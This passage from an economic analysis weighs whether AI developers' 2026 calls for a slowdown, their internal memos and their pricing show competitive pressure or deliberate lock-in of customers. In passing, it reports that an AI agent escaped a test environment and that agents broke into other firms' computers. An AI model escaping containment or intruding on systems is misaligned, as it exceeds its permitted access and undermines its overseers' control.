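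| Amodei, November | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators, official power to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Sales of existing models, and of new ones that the authorities do not block |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Nothing specific | Capability limits that rise as safeguards improve | Sales of existing models, and all development below the limit |

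By early December no new law had followed.

### How much the firms gave up on their own

In September David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. But a firm caught in a race would also fail that test, because slowing down alone gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 4.

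Both companies did slow down a little. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve security and alignment. VandeHei and Allen (2026) add in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic had also pushed back its release schedule, the only one of these steps that delays sales.

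These steps go slightly further than the simple race model predicts. They may still be ordinary prudence, since a company whose agents break into other firms' computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop and find out why. They also seem to slow progress only modestly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the waiting period to a model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two".

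Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, was less critical and thought that even a short wait would break the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the offer to hurt the company much, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

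### Whom a slowdown would protect

The game so far treats the firms as equals. If one is ahead and an agreement would keep it there, the total of 12 from a joint slowdown might split into 9 for the leader and 3 for the follower. Each still earns 4 if both go fast, so the leader wants the agreement and the follower does not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Anthropic, which in September was "currently winning that AI race" and preparing to sell shares to the public.

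If the plan only protected Anthropic's lead, it would be hard to explain why Altman and Musk endorsed it within hours, since they would have had every reason to attack it. Altman also announced that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do. But the four leading developers may share an interest in keeping everyone else out.

Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November outline, arguing that testing and reporting create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that firms making small custom models cannot. A $20 million compliance bill would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but all of it for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Economies of scale already favour large developers, and the fixed costs of regulation would add to that advantage.

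The answer depends on which firms a law covers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic framework that applied only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a threshold would exempt the small firms Sacks had in mind but still cover the competitor the leaders have most reason to fear, a well-funded newcomer with a serious chance of taking their customers. Exempting small developers also has a drawback, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models, especially open-weight ones.

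The type of limit also affects which firms it protects. If every developer must wait 60 days, a firm that is four months ahead stays about four months ahead. Under a capability threshold, the leader has to stop first, until it can show enough safeguards, while its rivals catch up and offer customers something just as good. A leader would therefore lose more of its advantage under a threshold than under a general delay, unless it is also the first to satisfy the regulator. Parekh reports that Amodei, who had considered a cap on computing power in September, now prefers thresholds, arguing that they reward developers for making models safer.

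Tim Scott, in an article first published by the news site Truthout, focuses more on who would write the rules than on start-ups. Regulators depend on the leading developers for technical knowledge, so those companies can help define what counts as a danger and which remedies are acceptable. If the government regulated the pace of AI development, it could come to depend on the few firms it is supposed to restrain. Scott accepts that many signatories may be sincere and that coordinated restraint may be necessary. Because his argument holds whatever their motives, it is a warning about power but only weak evidence about why firms hurry. It also applies to nearly all technical regulation. Governments can reduce the problem by paying for their own experts, but this is harder if the companies employ most of the people who understand the systems.

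Political pressure is another reason for firms to call for a slowdown. In September, members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly choosing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. For example, a firm that expects a payoff of 3 under such a crackdown will prefer an agreed slowdown worth 6, even if captive customers would have made an unregulated race worth 9.

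### What the firms wanted from lawmakers

A company's private requests to lawmakers may reveal more of what it wants than its published essays do. In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October the news organisation Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. The bill would have overridden some state laws.

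The draft let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

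Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Hashim also thought the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law, and saw it as a victory for the company's business interests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible, then promised to revise them.

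Six weeks later, Amodei's public outline asked for much more. It proposed that federal law mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that an agency be able to stop a training run even without an imminent risk. The backlash may have changed the company's position. Democrats had also won both houses in between, so the draft may have been a guess at what the old Congress would pass. Still, Anthropic wrote the October draft for lawmakers and did not expect the public to read it, which is a reason to doubt that the September essay fully described what the company wanted.

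Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject, and Meta lobbies on much besides AI. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to give developers relief from state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on such laws and later supported California's AI safety act.

Much larger amounts went into elections. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million. It campaigns for a single national set of AI rules in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta committed $65 million to funds that support state politicians friendly to the industry. Anthropic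 gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Brockman helped pay for a campaign against a leading sponsor of state AI regulation, and later signed a call for limits on superintelligence. These positions are consistent if he wants one national limit and no state laws. He may also have changed his mind, since the donations came before the incidents of the summer. Still, the donations are better evidence than the essay of what he was willing to pay for. Similarly, Anthropic's $20 million is some evidence that it wants binding rules, though not necessarily ones that would slow its own sales.

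### Who stayed out, and what nobody offered to slow

VandeHei and Allen name Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the companies whose leaders spoke out around November 30. Microsoft's part was small. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI business, told an interviewer that there was "no path forward without regulation", which did not commit the company to slowing down. VandeHei and Allen list nobody from Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, although some Meta employees had signed the July letter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed with Amodei all year about China and downloadable models. Berkowitz saw no similar movement among developers in China.

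Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia signed a different letter. "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", published four days before the employees' letter, called for wider use of open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3. The pattern partly fits the incentives of cloud providers and chipmakers, which profit from AI whoever develops it and so lose from a slowdown that leaves a developer's position relative to its rivals unchanged. It also fits the by-product reading, in which firms resist a slowdown because it reduces their sales. Willison noticed that Anthropic, which sells its own closed models, had not signed.

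But Google and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, and their leaders also supported the calls to slow down. Scott argues that these positions are consistent, because a company can profit both from widespread AI and from tight control of the most advanced systems. He thinks the outcome would be a two-tier system where most organisations come to rely on AI while a few companies keep the best models and the data centres. This requires no secret agreement, since each firm only has to follow its own interest.

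Slowing frontier development and speeding up adoption are compatible aims, and may even help each other. A developer that trains new models less often can move engineers and computing power to selling the ones it has. Its customers also have fewer occasions to compare suppliers when better models appear less often. Companies may also be more willing to adopt AI if what they build with it will not be out of date by the next quarter. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up a related argument with the motto "smooth AI is fast AI".

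However, a pause at a fixed level of capability would give rivals and open-weight models time to catch up, making it easier to leave. Which effect is stronger would depend on how long the pause lasted and how closely the developers followed one another.

The game shows why this matters for the test. The earlier version assumed that a firm wins captive customers by developing new models quickly. Suppose instead that it wins them by selling existing models quickly, and that the agreement allows this. Both firms then collect the extra 5 whether or not they slow the development of new models. Each earns 11 with the agreement and 9 without it, so both sign, even though both are making their customers dependent.

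The 2026 calls are therefore good evidence that competition pushes AI developers to build new models faster than they would like, at least for the four whose leaders endorsed a slowdown. They are much weaker evidence about how those firms sell their products. A company that rushed its products into offices and public agencies only because its rivals did should also welcome a binding limit on such selling. It might, for example, support a rule against switching on AI features in existing software before the customer asks for them. None of the four calls proposed such a limit.

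## What internal documents, testimony and public statements show

The calls for a slowdown reveal little about how AI firms plan to win and keep customers, but some private documents reveal more. These became public through leaks and two American lawsuits: the government's case against Google over web search and Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. An internal plan is good evidence of motive because colleagues are supposed to act on it. But a manager who wants a bigger budget may exaggerate, and lawyers choose the exhibits that help their side.

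### OpenAI's plan for a "super assistant"

In April 2025, the court in the Google case was considering how to restore competition in web search. One exhibit was OpenAI's plan for the first half of 2025, "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy". The US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025) lists it as exhibit RDX0355, dated December 2, 2024. The prefix suggests that Google introduced it. Google had good reason to, since a plan to replace its search engine helped it argue that it faced competition, as ETCentric's *OpenAI Seeks to Make ChatGPT New Gateway to the Internet* pointed out.

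OpenAI's planners wanted ChatGPT to become an assistant that "knows you" and can help with any task that a capable person could do on a computer. The everyday tasks included finding a home, contacting a lawyer, joining a gym and buying gifts. Laptop Mag's *An internal OpenAI doc reveals exactly how ChatGPT may become your "super-assistant"* (2025) has the longest extracts from the internal document. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*, the planners counted other chatbots as competitors in the near term, and added search engines, browsers and "even interactions with real people" in the longer term.

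Futurism (2025) read the list of tasks as a plan to make people rely on ChatGPT. The tasks may well have that effect, since someone whose assistant handles their calendar, emails and flat search would find it hard to give up, and a new assistant would have to learn everything about them again. But the planners' stated purpose was "making life easier", and the assistant would be hard to give up for the same reasons it was worth having. This fits the view that dependence is a by-product better than the view that it is the goal.

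The most suggestive part of OpenAI's plan, its explanation of how the company would build two "moats" in 2025, is redacted. A moat is an advantage that rivals cannot easily overcome, such as a barrier that keeps customers from leaving or a product that nobody else can match. The visible text gives the expected results as more daily use and a clearly better assistant, which fits a better product slightly more than a barrier.

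People in the industry had been worrying for some time about moats, or lasting advantages over competitors. In 2023 a Google researcher argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, because openly available models would beat both. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but disagreed with it and stressed that it was one employee's opinion. OpenAI's planners were more confident, listing a leading brand and a lead in research and computing power as advantages that they thought would, with hard work, "last for a while".

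The plan also put usage before revenue. New features did not have to earn money in the first half of 2025, but they were supposed to create enough "monetizable demand" for OpenAI to test new ways of charging in the second half. An invest-then-harvest strategy would begin this way, but so would many ordinary products, since it is hard to charge for a feature that few people have tried. The published extracts do not show that OpenAI expected its users to be stuck by the time it started charging.

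OpenAI's planners also warned of "powerful incumbents who will leverage their distribution to advantage their own products", and wanted people to be able to make ChatGPT the default assistant on Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's systems. They saw one competitor, whose name is blacked out, as the biggest threat because it could build similar functions into all its products without undermining its existing business. The Decoder guesses xAI, while Laptop Mag thinks only "Meta" would fit the space.

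This request was in OpenAI's interest, because a company trying to enter a market gains when customers can switch easily, and OpenAI was a newcomer on phones and browsers. It is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat its own users, because the request concerned other companies' default settings and OpenAI already had most of the chatbot market.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified on April 22, 2025 that the super assistant was aspirational for now, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025). He also supported the government's proposal to make Google share search data, because he was concerned about OpenAI's own dependence on a rival. In its closing slides, the US Department of Justice quoted him as saying the data would let OpenAI "own our own destiny" instead of relying on a partner for current information.

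### "Harder to replace"

A later OpenAI document comes much closer to the design reading. In a memo leaked to The Verge, Denise Dresser, the company's chief revenue officer, set out its priorities for the second quarter of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* describes the memo. OpenAI was building Frontier, a platform on which companies could run and supervise AI agents. Dresser argued that deeper integration would raise switching costs, and that every workflow on the platform would make OpenAI harder to remove. She urged colleagues to build around a "flywheel" in which better models would lead to more use, deeper integration and then customers adopting several products, which "makes us harder to replace".

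Here someone with authority over sales says that making it hard for customers to leave is a goal. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have made different choices without that goal. Companies want agents to remember past work, obey access rules and connect to internal systems, and any supplier that provides all this becomes harder to leave. Dresser also cited customers' need for control and security as a reason for the platform. A decision to withhold a tool for exporting data, for example, would be better evidence that the goal changed what OpenAI did.

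The memo also links lock-in to speed. Dresser thought the biggest obstacle to business use of AI was introducing it on a large scale, so OpenAI was creating a service called DeployCo to help companies do that. In her plan, faster adoption leads to deeper integration, which keeps customers from leaving. This matches most of the sequence that critics describe, but only for OpenAI's customers.

Competition is just as prominent in the memo. Dresser called the market "as competitive as I have ever seen it" and directed her sharpest passage at Anthropic, which had an early lead in coding tools. OpenAI was evidently hurrying because of a rival and also hoping to win customers that the rival would find hard to take, a mix of motives that the economic theory predicts.

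*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, which OpenAI published in early 2026, gives a different version of the flywheel. In it, computing power improves the models, better models attract users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power. This cycle does not depend on customers finding it hard to leave. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annual revenue grew roughly tenfold from $2 billion. The figures also suggest a simpler reason for haste, since a company that can sell nearly all its computing power will want more soon.

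### Why Microsoft invested in OpenAI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it and Microsoft, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and warned that they were a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. On May 18, 2026, the jury rejected those claims without deciding whether they had merit, because Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

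The early files concern cheap computing power. In 2016 OpenAI, then a small research lab, received $50 million of computing from Amazon for a commitment of $10 million. Sam Altman then negotiated what he called a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years. A Microsoft slide deck lists expected benefits including taking a well-known customer from Amazon, a better reputation in AI and a new audience of developers. These discounts were an investment in later sales, but OpenAI could still leave Amazon, and it moved to Microsoft partly because Altman disliked Amazon's terms.

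In 2017 Altman wanted far more computing power from Microsoft to train a system that played the video game Dota 2. He put the cost at about $300 million at list prices, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, thought the deal would need to generate more than $500 million in extra revenue. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI went to Google.

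A few months later Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He also feared that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and criticise Azure on the way out. A company determined to spread AI regardless of expense would probably have accepted Altman's offer. But Microsoft's executives may simply have doubted the technology, since the head of its AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of a breakthrough.

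Scott changed his mind because of Google's lead in training models. In June 2019 he wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder, that he "got very, very worried" when he examined how far behind Microsoft was. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI. The email is strong evidence of competitive pressure because Scott gave a rival's lead as a reason in private, to the people who would make the decision.

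In return for its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI, Microsoft obtained the exclusive right to provide the company's cloud computing and a licence to sell its technology. It also gained an effective veto over major decisions, because it had contributed 85% of the money. These terms made OpenAI dependent on Microsoft by contract, so they are evidence of deliberate design, but only for one company.

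Hood was more interested in selling computing power, an ordinary aim for a cloud provider. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, but she noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted it would restrict anyone much. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected the main financial gain to come from Azure revenue.

Investors can also make a developer hurry. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the company's most frequently cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that revenue before Microsoft invested as much as $10 billion more. In response, OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with companies. The target explains the rush to sell without assuming that OpenAI wanted captive customers, although Microsoft had reason to want those sales both as an investor and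 as the supplier of OpenAI's computing power.

The messages about ChatGPT's launch that November do not suggest a long-prepared plan to capture users. Altman described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology, and two members of OpenAI's board learned of the launch from Twitter. By late January, OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Altman told Nadella that the capacity shortage was the only real reason to rush out a paid version. OpenAI introduced that version at $20 a month on February 1, 2023, nine weeks after the launch, while most of its potential users were still waiting for access.

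### Fear of being the dependent one

In April 2022 Nadella wrote in an email that Microsoft might become the next IBM, and OpenAI the next Microsoft. In the 1980s IBM built a personal computer but left the operating system to Microsoft, then a small company, which went on to dominate the industry. Musk's lawyer used the email to show that Microsoft's motives were commercial, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'*. The email also shows that Nadella understood how the supplier of one layer of a technology can gain power over a larger partner, and that he feared this would happen to Microsoft.

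Both companies later made concessions to reduce that risk. Microsoft launched three of its own AI models and gave up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft lost its first claim on supplying OpenAI's new cloud capacity. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. Even a partner bound by exclusive terms could therefore loosen them, but OpenAI bargained as one of the world's largest buyers of computing power, an advantage that a hospital or small manufacturer would not have.

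The Next Web calls Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI a down payment on a "distribution monopoly". It cites a January 2023 memo in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected a return of $92 billion. The phrase is the outlet's own, and the projected sevenfold return shows only that Microsoft expected OpenAI to be very profitable, which a firm might hope for even if its customers were free to leave.

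### What executives tell the public

Dario Amodei's remark that power had concentrated "almost by accident" is only weak support for the by-product reading, although it can sound like a claim that nobody intended AI companies to become powerful. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei was speaking on a podcast about his discomfort with the randomness of who ends up leading companies that may soon "power so much of the economy". He was not explaining why customers come to depend on AI.

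Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is more informative. In it, he names AI companies as a risk, ranking them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He fears that a company could use its products to manipulate an enormous number of users. He also worries that extreme wealth will give a few people control of government policy. In discussing these two dangers, he does not mention the separate problem of businesses that cannot change their supplier.

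On the speed of adoption, Amodei writes that businesses are taking up AI "largely on the pure strength of the technology itself". This is the by-product reading, and he has a commercial interest in it because he sells the technology. Elsewhere he distinguishes customers who use AI to cut staff from those who use it to do more with the staff they have. He thinks any competitive AI company will have to serve both groups, but that it has some room to steer customers towards the second use. His account implies that competition leaves the firms some choice about how the economy adopts AI.

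Nadella (2026) addresses dependence on a supplier more directly in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*. He warns of a future in which every company gives up value to "a few models that eat everything they see". He compares this to the outsourcing that hollowed out industrial regions, and doubts that it would be politically acceptable. He proposes that each company build AI systems that learn from its own work, and judges a company's control by whether it can replace the underlying general model without losing what those systems have learned.

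Nadella's test is a good one, and it suits Microsoft. In *Satya's Convenient Truth*, Ojha thinks that Nadella is probably right, but notes that Microsoft owns the systems where employees work and companies keep their data and permissions. A law firm could therefore pass the test and still be locked in to Microsoft. If it built its learning system on Microsoft's cloud, it might be able to replace OpenAI's model with Anthropic's in an afternoon, but need a year to move the whole system to Amazon.

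### Whose dependence the firms had in mind

Most of these items fit one reading better than the others, but almost all of them concern a particular company or its own customers:

| Evidence | Best fit | Who would depend on whom |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "super assistant", 2024 | By-product | Users on ChatGPT |
| Its two redacted moats | Unclear | Unknown |
| Usage before revenue | Design or by-product | Users on ChatGPT, if they could not leave |
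| Complaint about distribution, and Turley's testimony | Competitive pressure | OpenAI on larger rivals |
| Dresser's memo, 2026 | Design and competitive pressure | Business customers on OpenAI |
| OpenAI's public flywheel, 2026 | By-product | Nobody in particular |
| Computing deals, 2016 | Competitive pressure | Nobody, since OpenAI could move |
| Scott's email, 2019 | Competitive pressure | Nobody, since the worry was Google's lead |
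| Exclusive rights and veto, 2019 | Design | OpenAI on Microsoft |
| Hood on Azure revenue, 2019 | By-product | Nobody in particular |
| $100 million revenue target, 2022 | By-product, with pressure from an investor | OpenAI on Microsoft's money |
| Nadella's IBM email, 2022 | Competitive pressure | Microsoft on OpenAI |
| Amodei's remark and essay, 2026 | Mostly by-product | The public on a few powerful companies |
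| Nadella's essay, 2026 | Competitive pressure | Other companies on model developers |

None of these documents, testimony or public statements shows an aim to make the economy dependent on AI in general. The closest are OpenAI's wish to be people's "interface to the internet" and Dresser's hope of turning the company from a seller of products into "operating infrastructure". If OpenAI achieved both, much of the economy would depend on it, but Dresser wanted those customers for OpenAI alone.

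The released passages also do not include a plan to remove alternatives to AI, or to benefit from a government's inability to do without it. This is only modest evidence that no such plans exist. The exhibits in the Google case were about search, and Musk's lawyers were looking for evidence that a charity had been betrayed. Neither case gave lawyers much reason to look for a plan to make hospitals or tax offices dependent on AI.

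The two cases also did not reveal most companies' plans. Anthropic was not a defendant in either, so it may be missing from the design rows only because nobody has leaked its sales plans. The same is true of Amazon, one of the cloud providers with the most to gain from general dependence on AI. Microsoft is another such provider, and its files contain detailed reasons for its investment in OpenAI but much less about how it planned to sell AI to its own customers afterwards.

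## Low prices and free offers

An invest-then-harvest strategy must eventually show up in prices, whatever executives write to each other. Horder gives the popular version of the charge in *Silicon Valley wants to control the economy*, using the example of Uber, which used investors' money to offer cheap rides, drove minicab firms out of business and then raised its fares. Horder fears that AI companies will do the same with office work, charging employers very little until the staff have gone and then charging whatever they like. On this account, a $20 chatbot subscription is "monstrously subsidized", and companies that charged the true cost would soon go bankrupt.

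The comparison with Uber is loose, because Uber drove out rival sellers, whereas Horder worries that AI companies' customers will replace their workers. An employer that has dismissed its staff depends on AI in general, and in the two-period example this dependence alone gave no supplier power over prices while a rival still sold at cost. The factual part of the charge, that AI companies sell at a loss, has become easier to check because OpenAI's accounts have leaked and Anthropic published its own before selling shares to the public.

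### Losses on answers and losses on research

A company can lose money on AI in two ways. It may charge less for an answer than the computing power behind it costs, in which case it is subsidizing use and every extra question adds to the loss. Or it may earn money on each answer but spend even more on research and on training its next model, a loss that does not subsidize use.

The latest headline figures do not separate the two. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic took in $17 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

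Slightly older accounts are more detailed. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | $16.28 billion |
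| Cost of revenue, mainly serving customers | $7.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Left from each dollar of revenue after that cost | 43 cents | 85 cents |
| Operating loss | $20.92 billion | $0.69 billion |

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. Without it, the operating loss would have been about $1.7 billion.

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and Zitron's figures do not show where OpenAI records the cost of answering them. Some of it may be in sales and marketing, which came to $5.73 billion. If that entire sum had gone on free answers, serving all users would have cost $13.23 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's revenue. The true cost is probably much lower, since OpenAI recorded only $527 million of its payments to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, under sales and marketing. Paying customers as a group therefore seem to have covered the cost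 of their own use and at least part of the cost of free use.

Anthropic's margin looks much higher. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses the same figure as the table. That figure is somewhat flattering because of how Anthropic accounts for sales through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud provider's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through Microsoft's cloud, so the two companies' margins are not directly comparable.

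A tougher check compares Anthropic's revenue with its whole computing bill, including training. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in late 2025, but $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the third-quarter figure at $1.72. In both of those 2026 quarters, Anthropic would have sold its service for more than the computing cost even if every chip had been answering customers rather than training models.

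Anthropic's third-quarter loss doesn't change this. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company attributing the loss to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and at high prices, and to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The hurried rental suggests that demand had exceeded supply, which would be unusual for a firm that had to give its product away.

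### A flat plan against the meter

An average can hide customers who pay far less than it costs to serve them, most likely heavy users on flat monthly plans. Software developers usually pay by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word. Sacra lists Anthropic's price for its Opus 5.5 model as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. By contrast, Anthropic's largest individual plan costs $200 a month.

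If a programmer's AI agent reads 100 million tokens and writes 5 million in a month, the bill at metered prices would be $400 plus $100, or $500. The $200 plan therefore gives a 60% discount, provided its limits allow that much use. The company may still receive more from the plan than it spends on serving the programmer. If the service costs 15 cents for every dollar of metered use, close to Anthropic's average across all its revenue, the company spends $75 and has $125 left for research and everything else.

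| User on the $200 plan | Tokens read and written | Metered price | Cost of serving | Kept or lost by the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 million and 0.5 million | $50 | $7.50 | Keeps $192.50 |
| Regular | 100 million and 5 million | $500 | $75 | Keeps $125 |
| Very heavy | 400 million and 20 million | $2,000 | $300 | Loses $100 |

On these assumptions, the supplier loses money only on users whose monthly use would cost more than about $1,333 at metered prices. The discount may also be smaller than it looks, because coding agents repeatedly reread the same files and Anthropic charges less for text its systems have already processed. If 80% of the regular user's input were repeated and cost a tenth of the normal price, the metered bill would fall from $500 to $212, only slightly more than the price of the plan.

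So Horder's "monstrous" subsidy probably exists for a minority of very heavy users. A company that tightens their limits or moves them to metered billing is reducing a loss. But moving the regular user from the $200 plan to a $500 metered bill would raise the price by 150% on an account that was already profitable. If no rival offered a similar flat plan, or if the programmer couldn't easily switch to one, the increase would look a lot like the company exploiting the programmer's dependence.

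### What the form of a price reveals

The way firms charge may also show what they want. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a model by the economists Alex Smolin, Dirk Bergemann and Alessandro Bonatti. A seller of AI doesn't know what each customer will use it for or how much the answers are worth to them. In the model, however, a customer's total demand for computing sums up their many tasks in a single number. The seller can offer a menu of token budgets, and customers reveal roughly how much they need by choosing one.

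A seller maximizing profit will charge heavy users more in total but less per token. It can do this with prepaid credit, cheaper tokens for customers who commit to a minimum monthly spend, or a subscription plus a charge for each token. If the seller instead wants to maximize the combined gains to itself and its customers, it will charge the same price for every token, equal to the cost of processing one more.

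The consumer plans fit the menu a profit-seeking firm would offer quite well. But when Smolin's analysis appeared in March 2026, developers paid per token, with no subscription or volume discount. Smolin took this as a sign that providers were putting adoption and growth before short-term profit, and cited rapid price cuts as support.

I would be a mistake to lean on this too heavily, because a uniform price can still be a high one.

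In the model, the value-maximising price equals the cost of one more token, whereas Anthropic's cost of revenue is about 15 cents per dollar of sales. A job worth 50 cents to a customer that costs 15 cents to run will not happen if the price is $1. A firm willing to give up profit for adoption would charge less than $1.

The absence of discounts was also temporary. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to get large customers to sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. The Toulouse model associates this minimum-spend plan with profit. By Smolin's measure, then, at least one leading developer had begun to shift from seeking adoption towards seeking profit by late 2026.

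### A dollar for a government agency

Some offers are clearly below cost. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply the business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Within a week Anthropic matched the price and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google then charged 47 cents per agency through 2026, and in September Elon Musk's xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. Microsoft gave agencies with its most expensive office package up to a year of its Copilot assistant for free.

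Anthropic now charges $20 a month for a basic business seat, so an agency with 10,000 staff would pay $2.4 million a year, plus any usage charges. The suppliers clearly hoped to sell something later. But the sequence of prices also looks as if rivals were responding to each other, and an agency could have had all four paid offers for $2.89. That makes it easy to use several suppliers at once, though staff may still forget how to do the work without AI.

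Renewals will be more informative than the opening prices, but most have yet to happen. OpenAI's first year ended in August 2026, but Google's offer runs to the end of 2026 and xAI's to March 2027. Anthropic's deal is little help in judging pricing because a political dispute disrupted it in February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. An increase from $1 to the standard price would be normal after any trial offer. A renewal price well above what rivals were asking from similar agencies would be a stronger sign that a firm was harvesting customers who depended on it.

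Offers in education work similarly. OpenAI gave college students in the United States and Canada its $20 plan free during the spring 2025 exam season, after which they could pay or go back to the free version. Google gave students in several countries a free year of its paid plan. OpenAI's product for American schoolteachers is free until June 2027.

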